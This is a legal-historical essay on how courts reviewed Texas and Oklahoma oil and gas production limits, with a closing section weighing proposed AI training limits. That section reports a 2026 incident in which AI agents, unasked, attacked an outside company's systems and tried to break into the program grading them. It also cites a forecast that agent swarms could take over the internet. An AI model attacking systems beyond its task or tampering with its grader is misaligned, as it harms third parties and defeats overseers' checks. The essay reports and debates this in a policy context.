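The limit per well fell by more than 85 percent while the state was losing in court. The main cause was drilling, although the cuts in the autumn of 1931 were partly defiance. Officials held the field's total output fairly steady and divided it among more and more wells. The limit for the whole field fell only about 6 percent, from 400,000 barrels a day in September 1931 to 375,000 a year later. Fewer than 1,800 wells producing 225 barrels a day each would have reached the first limit, whereas more than 8,000 wells shared the second.

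The owners had sued Wolters along with the commission, and in November they added Governor Sterling to the suit. Sterling and Wolters testified that they had not issued the orders to affect prices, or even to limit production for its own sake. They said they believed that if the field produced more than 400,000 barrels a day, angry people would dynamite wells and start something like a war.

In *Constantin v. Smith* (1932), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas found no evidence to justify that belief. Nobody had rioted, the courts were open, and no witness could point to violence or a threat against any particular property. A defence witness testified that the governor had taken over "the proration end" while "the conservation end" remained with the commission. This was only one person's wording, but it suggests that some of the people running the limits did not see them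 as conservation.

Hutcheson, again writing for three judges, held that the Texas constitution gave the governor no power to suspend the law by proclamation, and that soldiers helping to enforce the law had no more power than civil officers. The judges forbade the governor and his officers to limit the owners' production, but they did not let the owners open their wells fully, because both sides accepted that running every well in the field at capacity would waste oil. They preferred to make the injunction conditional on the owners producing no more than the commission, after examining their wells, found they could produce without waste. They did not decide the owners' complaint against the commission because neither side had offered evidence on it.

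The governor appealed, and in *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932) the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him on federal grounds. Chief Justice Hughes assumed, without deciding, that Texas law allowed what the governor had done. The owners still had a Fourteenth Amendment right to use their property, subject to reasonable regulation against waste, and a right to ask a federal court whether the commission's orders were reasonable. The governor's lawyers argued that no judge could review his finding of an emergency. Hughes replied that a governor could then escape any constitutional limit by claiming it was necessary to do so.

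The ruling does not require a state to wait for a disaster before acting. Hughes accepted that a governor has wide discretion to call out troops and to choose how to put down real disorder. But when officials cite an emergency to restrict property, a court may examine whether the emergency exists and whether the restriction is related to it. Sterling lost on the facts, because the trial judges had found at most threats of violence, which ordinary policing could have handled.

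### The experts' conflict in People's Petroleum

With the governor no longer an obstacle, producers challenged the commission again. They now had a stronger legal argument than MacMillan's, because the Act of August 1931 expressly prohibited limits based on market demand. But on July 19, 1932, in *People's Petroleum Producers v. Sterling* (1932), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas denied them a temporary injunction because they had not shown clearly enough that the limits were unreasonable.

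The commission then weakened its own case by raising the East Texas limit from 325,000 barrels a day to 375,000, against the opinion of its advisers and without hearing any evidence for the change. It cut the limits for other Texas fields by about the same total amount. If it had based the limits on what each reservoir could bear, it would have had no reason to cut production in one field because it had allowed more in another. The change makes sense only if the commission was dividing a fixed amount of sales among the fields.

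At the full trial, the experts disagreed about what pushed the oil towards the wells. The commission's witnesses said it was water, and that the limits kept production slow enough for the water to follow the oil closely and sweep it out of the rock. The producers' witnesses said it was gas, and that such an orderly advance of water was neither necessary nor possible. They argued that the limits caused waste by ignoring how much gas each well used to produce a barrel of oil.

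The commission's experts and the producers' witnesses disagreed even about how much water had already entered the reservoir. Wells had removed about 200 million of its estimated 6 billion barrels of oil. The experts believed that water had replaced nearly all of the oil removed, while the witnesses estimated that only 60 million barrels of water had entered. Both sides agreed that nobody knew how to recover more than about 40 percent of the field's oil, so the choice of method could affect a large amount of oil.

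In *People's Petroleum Producers, Inc. v. Smith* (1932), decided in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, Hutcheson called the experts equal in "cocksureness". He proposed to let their theories cancel out and to decide the case on the undisputed facts. The commission had never tested how much each producer could take without injuring the field, and had stopped others from finding out. Its limit always kept Texas within the quota agreed through the Oil States Advisory Committee. The experts had produced their physical reasons to support a figure already chosen.

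Hutcheson concluded on October 24, 1932, that no reasonable person could believe the orders had any real relation to preventing physical waste. The evidence about the commission's purpose supports this well, but his treatment of the experts is less convincing. He called their testimony a draw. Texas law presumed the commission's orders valid and made producers prove otherwise, so if it was a draw, the commission should have won on the question of physical waste. He also wrote that the producers' witnesses had completely overthrown the commission's theories, which is hard to reconcile with a draw.

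The commission's theory might have been correct even if the commission adopted it for a bad reason. If water was driving the field, slow production could have saved a great deal of oil. But the commission had made this hard to establish. Judges have less reason to trust an agency that prevents tests and then relies on scientific uncertainty than one that has tried to find the answer.

Hutcheson gave a second reason for striking the orders down, which would have applied even if the law had allowed market-demand limits. The commission gave every well the same allowance of 40 barrels a day, although potentials ranged from 200 barrels a day or less to 30,000. A 200-barrel well could therefore produce 20 percent of its potential, and a 30,000-barrel well about 0.13 percent. The plaintiffs' wells stood over the thickest oil-bearing sand. They would lose oil to weaker wells on the eastern edge of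 the field and eventually flood as the water rose. He held that this took the plaintiffs' oil and gave it to their neighbours, although the statute required a fair division.

The governor called the legislature back for a special session the following month. In *Burford v. Sun Oil Co.* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court later attributed that session to the ruling. Hutcheson had asked the commission to show that limits based on demand would save oil. The legislators changed the definition of waste so that the commission no longer had to show this.

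### An agency's authority and a legislature's power

In *MacMillan*, Hutcheson decided only that the Railroad Commission had no authority under Texas law to limit oil production to support its price. He did not address whether the legislature could grant that authority, so the case does not hold that a state may not limit production for that purpose. A legislature can pass a statute giving an agency the authority it lacks, unless the Constitution denies that power to the legislature itself.

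For this reason *MacMillan* does not conflict with *Champlin*, in which Oklahoma's statute authorised the orders and the company mainly argued that the Constitution forbade them. The Texas producers succeeded with much the same complaint about price because they only had to show that the commission had exceeded its statute. The statutes explain much of the difference in results, though Hutcheson was also far more sceptical of the commission's evidence than Justice Butler had been of Oklahoma's. A limit on AI training would also need both statutory authority and consistency with the Constitution. An agency relying on a general instruction to keep AI safe would be more open to Hutcheson's objection that it had exceeded its statute than one whose statute expressly let it cap computation.

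The November 1932 Act resolved the objection that the commission lacked authority, but individual orders could still be unconstitutional. A producer could still argue that a particular limit was arbitrary, or that the way the commission divided the total took oil from one owner and gave it to another. According to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission, some producers continued to obtain federal injunctions after the Act passed.

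Danciger sued again and evidently lost, since it appealed. In *Danciger Oil & Refining Co. of Texas v. Smith* (1933), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas considered whether the commission's order had any foundation in reason, or whether the company's evidence was too weak to overcome the presumption that the order was valid. This test is much harder for a producer to meet than showing that the commission had looked at market demand. In *Danciger Oil & Rfg. Co. v. Smith*, the U.S. Supreme Court later reversed the judgment because this case, too, had become moot.

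The East Texas well owners in *Amazon Petroleum Corporation v. Railroad Commission* (1934), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, faced the same change in the law. They sued to escape penalties under state oil statutes that they called unconstitutional, illegal and confiscatory, and Hutcheson again wrote the opinion. His earlier rulings could no longer help them on the main point, because the commission now had express authority to consider demand, but they could still use what he had written in *People's Petroleum* about excessive limits and unfair shares. In 1940 the U.S. Supreme Court told federal judges not to replace the commission's judgment with their own, even given convincing proof that a different result would have been better. Texas went on limiting output to market demand until 1972.

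## When courts look behind a stated public purpose

A judge who doubts the stated reason for a rule can ask what the officials wanted, what the rule does, or whether it could reasonably serve a lawful end. Suppose a city bans food stalls from a square. The councillors wanted to please a restaurant owner, and the ban moves lunchtime sales from the stalls to the restaurant, but it also keeps a lane clear for fire engines. A judge who looks at motive will strike the ban down, while one who asks only whether it could reasonably serve a lawful end will uphold it.

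After *Champlin*, the U.S. Supreme Court increasingly asked the more lenient question when reviewing economic rules. But in 1937 it struck down a Texas limit on natural gas, and the facts of that case help explain why it had accepted Oklahoma's limits on oil.

### A gas limit that saved no gas

The Texas Panhandle held the largest natural gas field in the United States. Several companies had built pipelines from it to Chicago, Denver and other distant cities, but most of these companies carried only gas from their own leases. The owners of another 301 wells, with about 20 percent of the field's "sweet" gas (the kind fit for heating and lighting), had no pipeline, so they had sold their gas for wasteful uses. Some plants extracted a little gasoline from the gas and released the rest, which held 97 percent of the fuel value, into the air. According to the state's evidence, plants released 709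 billion cubic feet this way in two and a half years.

In 1935 the Texas legislature banned such uses of sweet gas. Heating and lighting were almost the only lawful uses left, the region had few people, and nobody could store the gas, so the owners without pipelines had to stop producing. That December the Railroad Commission limited the whole field's output to market demand. It divided the total among all the wells, half by acreage and half by potential, and the pipeline companies' shares were too small to meet their contracts. A company with customers for 100 million cubic feet a day that was allowed to produce only 70 million (invented figures) would have had to buy the other 30 million from its neighbours, and the same amount of gas would have left the field.

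In *Consolidated Gas Utilities Corporation v. Thompson* (1936), Judge Hutcheson found that the commission had "designedly fixed" the companies' limit below their needs. In *Thompson v. Consolidated Gas Utilities Corp.* (1937), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously agreed that the order took private property for the benefit of other private owners. Justice Brandeis wrote that the law reports contained "no more glaring instance" of this.

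The companies resembled Champlin in having their own customers and wasting nothing, but the other facts were very different.

| | *Champlin* (oil) | *Thompson* (gas) |
|---|---|---|
| What the company wanted to produce | The whole flow of its wells | Enough for its contracts, about 10 percent of its wells' capacity or less |
| Effect on the reservoir | Loss of shared pressure and recoverable oil | No underground waste |
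| Likely drainage | Towards the company's wells | Away from the companies' wells |
| What owners without buyers would do | Produce anyway and waste oil on the surface | Stop, because the 1935 law forbade them to produce |

In the western part of the field, the pipeline companies owned 56 percent of the reserves but had taken only 12 percent of the gas produced so far. Gas was moving from under their land to other owners' wells, and they would now have to pay those owners for it. The state had also banned the waste directly, so Justice Butler's argument about how the neighbours would respond did not apply.

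Brandeis wrote that the order's "sole purpose" was to make the companies buy gas. The trial judges had inferred this purpose from the order's effects and the history of the field, not from an official's admission. Brandeis also accepted their findings that the companies caused no waste and drained no gas from other owners, so limiting the companies' production could not serve either purpose the state claimed. This decided the case because it left the transfer of sales to other owners as the only explanation. He wrote that if the limit had prevented waste or unfair drainage, the benefit to other owners would have been no objection.

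The history made the inference easier. A 1931 Texas law had openly ordered pipeline companies to buy gas from other owners, and a federal court held it unconstitutional. The commission then tried limits under its general conservation powers, and later under the 1932 law on market demand, but judges blocked both attempts. Brandeis treated the 1935 limit as another form of the 1931 order.

The state's lawyers argued that the legislature would not have banned the wasteful uses without giving the affected owners another outlet. If so, sharing the market was a concession needed to pass a ban that saved a great deal of gas, which sounds like a public purpose. Brandeis replied that nobody knew whether this was true, and that the companies had never consented to the bargain. The point about consent is somewhat weak, since people seldom consent to the compromises behind a law. His stronger argument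 was that the state had made the companies bear the cost without compensation, although they had not caused the waste.

### Price control becomes lawful

In *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), three years before *Thompson*, the U.S. Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine that had made price an awkward subject in *Champlin*. New York's Milk Control Board had set a minimum price of nine cents for a quart of milk sold in a store. Leo Nebbia, a grocer in Rochester, sold two quarts and a five-cent loaf of bread for 18 cents, and a court convicted him. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four.

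Justice Roberts wrote that "affected with a public interest", the phrase Champlin had relied on, meant only that the state had an adequate reason to control the business. A price rule was invalid only if it was arbitrary, discriminatory or demonstrably irrelevant to a policy the legislature was free to adopt.

Strictly, this made price control a permissible means, and the state still needed a public end, but Roberts accepted a broad range of ends. A legislature could act if competition failed to protect consumers, caused harmful waste, threatened the supply of a necessity or was likely to destroy the industry. He cited *Champlin* as an example of preventing waste, which was now one of several grounds.

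Justice McReynolds, dissenting, thought the order did not fit its purpose because it fixed what a shop charged for milk but let the farmer accept any price from a dealer. Roberts relied on a legislative inquiry that had heard 254 witnesses and found that price-cutting in shops lowered the wholesale price, on which farmers depended. That reasonable connection between the order and its purpose was enough. Although Roberts did not examine anyone's honesty, he mentioned an "honest effort" to correct the problem, which suggests that motive still mattered to some extent.

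Justice Butler, who wrote *Champlin*, joined the dissent in *Nebbia*, which supports the view that he would have taken proof of price-fixing in Oklahoma seriously. *Nebbia v. New York (1934)*, a critical account by the Institute for Justice, a public-interest law firm, says that the judges abdicated their duty to scrutinise economic rules. After the decision, legislatures had less need to conceal an aim of supporting prices. But *Nebbia* did not help Texas in *Thompson*, where the state had moved sales from one group of owners to another without showing any public benefit.

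### Disputed oil science

The experts had never agreed in East Texas, but in *Thompson* Hutcheson described the expert evidence on the main physical questions as "on the whole without conflict". That agreement made it fairly easy to reject the commission's claims about waste.

A 1938 order let each well in East Texas produce 2.32 percent of its hourly potential each day, or up to 20 barrels if that was more. The minimum, meant to keep weak wells open, used up about 385,000 of the field's 522,000 barrels. Rowan & Nichols had wells in a deep, rich part of the field, and the formula gave each about 22 barrels a day. The trial judge concluded that the commission was in effect giving every well the same amount and letting the neighbours drain the company's oil. Hutcheson had struck down a flat allowance for much the same reason in 1932.

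The U.S. Supreme Court's *Railroad Commission of Texas et al. v. Rowan & Nichols Oil Co* (1940) reversed the judgment. The company's experts wanted the commission to divide output according to the volume of oil-bearing sand under each lease. The commission's experts replied that this would give the company too much, because water pressure was pushing oil eastward across the field and the company would also capture its neighbours' oil. Justice Frankfurter thought it would be "presumptuous" for judges to choose between them. He added that the commission could properly consider how closing small wells would affect the Texas economy.

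Roberts dissented, although he had written *Nebbia*. He saw a difference between deferring to a legislature's economic policy and letting a commission give one owner's oil to another, and he thought *Thompson* required judges to test the order. Frankfurter replied in a footnote that the order in *Thompson* had not been an attempt to prevent waste or protect fair shares. Frankfurter's distinction holds if the East Texas formula was a real attempt to divide the oil fairly. Roberts objected that nobody could know this without examining the evidence, as the trial judge had done.

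The commission had meanwhile issued a new order that also took account of pressure and the quality of the sand, and the company challenged that too. Frankfurter (1941), in *Railroad Comm'n of Tex. v. Rowan & Nichols Oil Co*, noted that the company's own expert had estimated the field's remaining oil at 3.18 billion barrels, a billion more than his estimate in another case a year earlier. Frankfurter called the limits on the field's total output "incontestably valid". The company was challenging only how the commission had divided that total.

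In these decisions, the Court asked only whether the commission's method could reasonably serve conservation and a fair division of the oil. But if any conflict among experts were enough to uphold an order, a commission could protect itself by hiring one expert. Frankfurter answered this in part by noting that the commission held hearings and could keep correcting its formula. Under the second order, the company's share had risen from 154 to 260 barrels a day. Owners could also still argue in the Texas courts that an order violated the Texas statute.

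### A minimum price for gas

Oklahoma finally fixed a price openly in 1946, when its commission ordered that nobody take gas from the Guymon-Hugoton field for less than seven cents per thousand cubic feet at the well. A second order required Cities Service, which ran an interstate pipeline, to buy gas from another producer, Peerless, at that price.

In *Cities Service Co. v. Peerless Co.* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld both orders. The commission had found that low prices were causing economic waste and encouraging physical waste, and there was enough evidence for that finding. Low prices probably encouraged physical waste because people are careless with cheap fuel, as Marshall and Meyers argued about crude oil. The justices did not care whether a milder rule would have worked as well. A company could therefore no longer win in federal court by showing that the state should have regulated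 storage or wasteful uses instead of prices.

In the companion case, *Phillips Petroleum Co. v. Oklahoma* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court also upheld the minimum price against a challenge from a producer that bought no gas from others in the field.

The order to buy from Peerless looks very much like the one in *Thompson*. The cases came out differently partly because Oklahoma's commission had supported its finding of waste, whereas the judges in *Thompson* had heard the evidence of waste and rejected it. The justices had also become more deferential in the thirteen years between the cases. In 1950 they named protecting the state's economy as a possible justification, alongside preventing waste and ensuring fair shares.

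A later dispute tested the limits of the conservation argument. Phillips had acquired gas rights from the Cabot company and agreed as part of the deal to pay Cabot four cents per thousand cubic feet for a share of the gas. In 1952 the state's minimum price rose to 9.8262 cents. Judge Huxman (1954), in *Phillips Petroleum Co. v. Cabot Carbon Co*, held that Phillips had to pay Cabot the official minimum, because the state could also protect the economic interests of everyone with a share in the field. Judge Pickett dissented, citing *Thompson*. He argued that the minimum had served its purpose once Phillips received it for the gas, and that raising Cabot's payment saved no gas. Pickett was right about conservation, and Huxman could uphold the payment only because he counted a fair return to owners as a public purpose in itself.

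### What the word "waste" still did

After *Nebbia*, states hardly needed to describe a production limit as waste prevention to satisfy due process. A court could uphold a market-demand limit as a reasonable attempt to save an industry from ruin, and in *Cities Service* the Court accepted an openly fixed price. The state still needed a public purpose, and *Thompson* suggests that calling production waste was not enough to establish one. The Texas law in that case defined production beyond market demand as waste, but the pipeline companies produced only what they had already sold.

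The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Parker v. Brown* (1943) is good evidence that states had little need to hide an aim of supporting prices. California required raisin growers to hand over much of their crop to a committee that controlled its sale, in order to keep prices up. The justices said plainly that the programme restricted competition and maintained prices, and upheld it against challenges under federal antitrust law and the Constitution's commerce clause. The California legislature had nonetheless given its purpose as preventing "economic waste" in marketing crops.

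The stated purpose mattered more under statutes, because conservation laws mostly defined a commission's powers in terms of waste. A 1932 Texas law let the commission limit gas production to market demand, but Hutcheson read it as a way to prevent waste. He blocked one set of Panhandle gas orders because he found that they did not prevent waste. An official who admitted to pursuing price alone would have risked the same result, regardless of what *Nebbia* allowed the legislature to do.

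A sincere conservation aim did not protect a state from federal law. In 1955 the U.S. Supreme Court held that Oklahoma could not set a minimum price for gas sold to an interstate pipeline after production and gathering had ended, because Congress had given a federal agency the power to regulate such sales. Kansas later ordered an interstate pipeline company to buy evenly from the wells connected to it. Justice Brennan likewise asked whether the state had regulated in an area reserved to the federal government, and Kansas also lost.

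The word "waste" remained useful in politics because preventing waste could be described as a benefit to everyone. It was easier to tell motorists that limits saved the state's oil than that they kept petrol expensive. The word also let oil companies ask for limits without appearing to ask for a cartel, which explains why Penn's committee kept to it on its lawyers' advice.

### Rational-basis review today

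Judges now apply rational-basis review to most economic laws. The challenger must rule out every reasonably conceivable justification, and the state need not produce evidence for any of them. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription. The justices came up with possible health reasons themselves. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Court said that a conceivable reason was enough, whether or not it had actually motivated the legislature.

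*Minnesota v. Clover Leaf Creamery* (1981) is closer to the oil cases because the state said it was conserving resources. Minnesota banned the sale of milk in throwaway plastic containers but allowed paperboard cartons. A trial judge found that the real aim was to help local dairies and the pulpwood industry. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban because legislators could reasonably have believed it would save energy and reduce waste. The Court said it would accept a legislature's stated aims unless the circumstances showed that they could not have been a goal of the law.

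On this approach, Kennamer's evidence against Oklahoma would probably have been irrelevant. A modern judge could assume that the commissioners wanted higher oil prices and still uphold their orders, because without them owners who had no buyers might have produced oil and wasted it. The order in *Thompson* would be harder to defend, but a state's lawyers would have more freedom to suggest reasons for it than they had in 1937. Different rules apply when a law burdens a fundamental right such as free speech.

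The U.S. Supreme Court continued the deferential approach in two 2025 decisions. In *United States v. Skrmetti*, it applied rational-basis review to Tennessee's ban on certain medical treatments for transgender minors and repeated that states have wide discretion where medical and scientific evidence is uncertain. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a railway that would carry oil out of Utah, it told judges to defer substantially to a federal agency's technical judgments in environmental reviews. That is close to what Frankfurter said about oil reservoirs, though *Seven County* applied a federal statute, not the due process clause.

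### Whether protecting an industry is reason enough

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a rule is valid when the only believable reason for it is to protect a business from competition. In three of the main cases, people who wanted to sell coffins without arranging funerals challenged laws in Tennessee, Oklahoma and Louisiana that allowed only licensed funeral directors to sell them.

In *Craigmiles v. Giles* (2002), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Tennessee and three other states, struck down Tennessee's rule. The state said the rule protected public health and grieving customers. But Tennessee did not require anyone to be buried in a coffin, and nothing suggested that funeral directors sold safer ones. The judges rejected the state's reasons, found that the rule let funeral homes charge more, and held that shielding a particular group from competition was not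 a legitimate purpose.

The Fifth Circuit reached the same result for Louisiana in *St. Joseph Abbey v. Castille* (2013), where the sellers were Benedictine monks who made wooden coffins. The court accepted that a judge may supply a justification the legislature never mentioned, but not one that makes no sense given the rule's history and the rest of the state's law.

The Tenth Circuit upheld Oklahoma's almost identical rule in *Powers v. Harris* (2004). The majority held that protecting a local industry is a legitimate state interest unless it violates a specific constitutional provision or a federal law. The Second Circuit agreed in *Sensational Smiles v. Mullen* (2015), which concerned a Connecticut rule that only dentists could aim a teeth-whitening lamp at a customer's mouth. The court thought the rule might protect people's health, but added that it would have upheld the rule even if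 it only protected dentists from competition.

Judges who accept protectionism can point out that legislatures often help favoured industries through subsidies and licences, and that the U.S. Supreme Court has often let them. They also doubt that a judge can tell a selfish law from a compromise. The objection is that if helping the beneficiary counts as a legitimate end, every rule that helps somebody is rational by definition, and the test excludes nothing. Either side can quote *Nebbia*, which allowed New York to save an industry from destruction, because the state also wanted to secure the public's milk supply.

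The second view seems better, because under the first, no law could fail the test. But the disagreement affects few cases. In *Powers*, one judge rejected protectionism as a sufficient reason but still voted to uphold the rule because he thought it might protect consumers. In *Tiwari v. Friedlander* (2022), the Sixth Circuit doubted the wisdom of a Kentucky law that kept out new home health agencies unless they proved a need for their services, but upheld it because the state had plausible reasons other than protecting existing agencies. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear *St. Joseph Abbey* and *Sensational Smiles*, so the disagreement remained.

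### Reasons supplied by an agency

The Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies, but not legislatures, to give reasons for their decisions, and it allows a judge to set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary.

In 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said that the Justice Department had asked for the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. Records in the lawsuit that followed showed that he had wanted the question since soon after he took office, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) the U.S. Supreme Court held that the explanation seemed "contrived" and sent the decision back.

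The justices found that the Constitution and the census law allowed Ross to ask the question, and that the evidence before him could support his choice. They also said that an official may have political reasons he does not mention. But they ruled against him because his stated reason did not match the record of how he had reached his decision. A legislature that had ordered the same question could not have lost on that ground, because under *Beach* its real reasons would not have mattered.

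The Texas Railroad Commission would have been vulnerable under this rule in 1931, but the Act does not bind state agencies. The justices also called the census case unusual. An agency that has time can often correct the problem by deciding again for reasons it is willing to state. In the census case, the government ran out of time to print the forms and dropped the question.

### Facts that have made judges suspicious

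A rule looks suspicious when it would not produce its claimed benefit even if everyone obeyed it, as with the gas limit in *Thompson*. Such evidence is powerful because it does not require proof of anyone's motives, and it can defeat a rule even under a lenient test.

An earlier failed attempt to reach the same result openly, like Texas's before *Thompson*, also counts against a state. A second attempt can still be sincere if the state has found a new reason or new evidence since then.

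Judges have noticed when officials chose a policy first and a reason for it afterwards, as happened with the East Texas oil limit in *People's Petroleum* and with the census citizenship question. Officials often favour a policy before they have all the evidence, so the order matters most when they also avoided finding out whether they were right, as the Railroad Commission did.

Courts may also doubt a state's stated purpose when the state ignores larger sources of the same danger, as Tennessee did by allowing burial without a coffin. Kennamer made a similar point in *Champlin* about the oil well that was wasting gas. This alone is weak evidence, because *Lee Optical* lets a legislature deal with one part of a problem at a time. Claiming an emergency that nobody can document does more damage to a state's case, as Governor Sterling found in *Sterling v. Constantin*.

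Judges also look at who benefits and whether officials knew beforehand who would. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court let a Connecticut city force homeowners to sell for a development plan, but warned that a city may not use a public purpose as a pretext for helping a particular private party. Justice Kennedy, whose vote was needed for the majority, noted that most of the businesses that would benefit were unknown when the city adopted its plan. In *Thompson*, by contrast, the state knew in advance exactly which wells would gain.

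Remarks about money are the least reliable sign that a court will reject a stated purpose. Courts upheld Oklahoma's orders despite Governor Murray's demand for oil at a dollar a barrel, and Minnesota's ban despite the finding in *Clover Leaf* that legislators wanted to help local industry. Courts have given such remarks more weight against an agency than against a legislature, and the decision in Ross's case relied mainly on emails and memoranda written before he announced his reason.

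## Catastrophic risk as the reason for an AI training limit

Oil producers went to court over output limits that were already in force. In the United States, an AI training limit is so far only a proposal, and some of the best-known calls for slower AI development do not include such a limit.

### Who has proposed what

A developer trains an AI model by running a vast number of calculations on text and other data, then runs copies of the finished model for customers. A training limit would restrict the training of new models, but customers could keep using existing ones.

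*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is the strictest proposal. It defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban the development of superintelligence and pause work on less capable but still "advanced" AI until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

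According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the head of the new department would adjust that figure every year. A hypothetical chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need 317 years to do that many, and 10,000 of them would need about twelve days. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (adjust a finished model with extra training) such a system, or release one that was not already out. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that after the pause, developers would have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing the result.

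Two other bills would affect training less directly. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 also sets a threshold, 10²⁶ operations according to Congress Docket, but uses it to define which systems count as advanced for a federal testing programme, not to cap them. A bill Sanders introduced in March 2026 would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). That would limit the computation for running models as well as for training them.

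On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies made a milder request in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The software blogger Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist. According to Fortune (2026), the signers wrote that the world lacks the tools to slow frontier AI deliberately and asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a stop or a pause.

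Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed the letter and then went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the access an employee has, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. He said that pacing does not mean halting training. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human help. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", so he and Sanders both want AI to advance more slowly but disagree about the remedy.

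### The opponents, and the law in December 2026

President Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. His main argument is that the United States is racing China to superintelligence, and that the winner will get everything that matters. His Executive Order 14409 ruled out mandatory licensing of new models before release.

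His officials have been more cautious about particular models. According to Fortune, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided that it had similar capabilities. These restrictions applied to release, not training, but they show that a government opposed to a general slowdown still considers some models dangerous.

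Other opponents accept the danger but object to the remedy. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar told reporters that some people in the technology industry oppose a compulsory American pause unless there is an international agreement. A pause could also delay medical advances. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people would die because of a year's delay.

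Both versions of the Sanders and Casar bill were still in committee in November. Democrats won control of Congress that month, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Both fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) therefore describes the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain. One Democrat was reworking a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, but the bill would not cap training.

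### A harm that has not happened yet

The argument that won in *Champlin* had four premises: oil waste was a harm the state could prevent, private restraint failed because rivals kept pumping, a limit reduced the waste, and any effect on the price was incidental. Supporters of an AI training limit need an equivalent of each premise.

Everyone accepts that a government may try to prevent mass deaths, but people disagree about whether AI is likely to cause them. Oklahoma and Texas could point to losses that had already happened, such as the flooded wells of the Hendrick field. Some of the underground loss was inferred, and experts argued bitterly about it, but regulators could learn from one damaged field before they dealt with the next. They have no earlier example of an AI catastrophe on the scale that Sanders fears, comparable to Chernobyl or a global pandemic.

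The best evidence so far is a July 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Amodei, nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets, which were unrelated to their task, and they also tried to break into the program that graded their performance. Similar but less serious incidents had occurred at other companies, including his own. He concedes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

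He bases his forecast on the agents' disregard for the limits of their task and on his expectation that future agents will be much more capable. In September he wrote that within six to twelve months a swarm of such agents might take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Developers might correct the behaviour before then, or the capabilities might arrive later than he expects. Because he gave a timeframe, it should be possible to say by September 2027 whether models have reached that level.

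The incident also supports a narrower remedy than a training limit. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto writes that such hacks can be read either as the autonomous behaviour of an uncontrollable technology or as "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence". The right remedy depends on which reading is correct. If OpenAI was careless about isolating its tests, the government could require better isolation, much as a state could have banned earthen pits without limiting oil output. If agents keep finding ways around good isolation, there is a stronger case for not training more capable ones yet.

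People who want to slow AI down also disagree widely about how dangerous it is. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who supports the ban, told the Associated Press that the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe" on the current path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Thezvi considers even Anthropic's safeguards woefully inadequate.

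Such disagreements make it hard to decide what a limit is worth. Suppose a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $100 billion a year if the annual chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100, but $100 million if it is 1 in 100,000. A limit that costs the economy $10 billion a year and halves the risk would prevent $50 billion of expected losses a year on the higher estimate, but only $50 million on the lower one. These two estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 1,000, whereas the experts in East Texas disagreed by a factor of about three over how much water had entered the reservoir, and drilling and testing could eventually have narrowed that gap.

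The fact that no AI catastrophe has happened yet is a poor reason to do nothing, because a government that waits for the first one will act too late. But the same reasoning would support any restriction, however severe, so regulators cannot use it to decide how low to set a training limit. They need evidence about what models of a given size can do and how their developers control them.

### Rivals who will not wait

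The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" argue that no single company or country can slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a problem familiar from oil, in which each company races because the others do. Casar does not think voluntary commitments are enough, since other industries don't get to choose their own level of risk.

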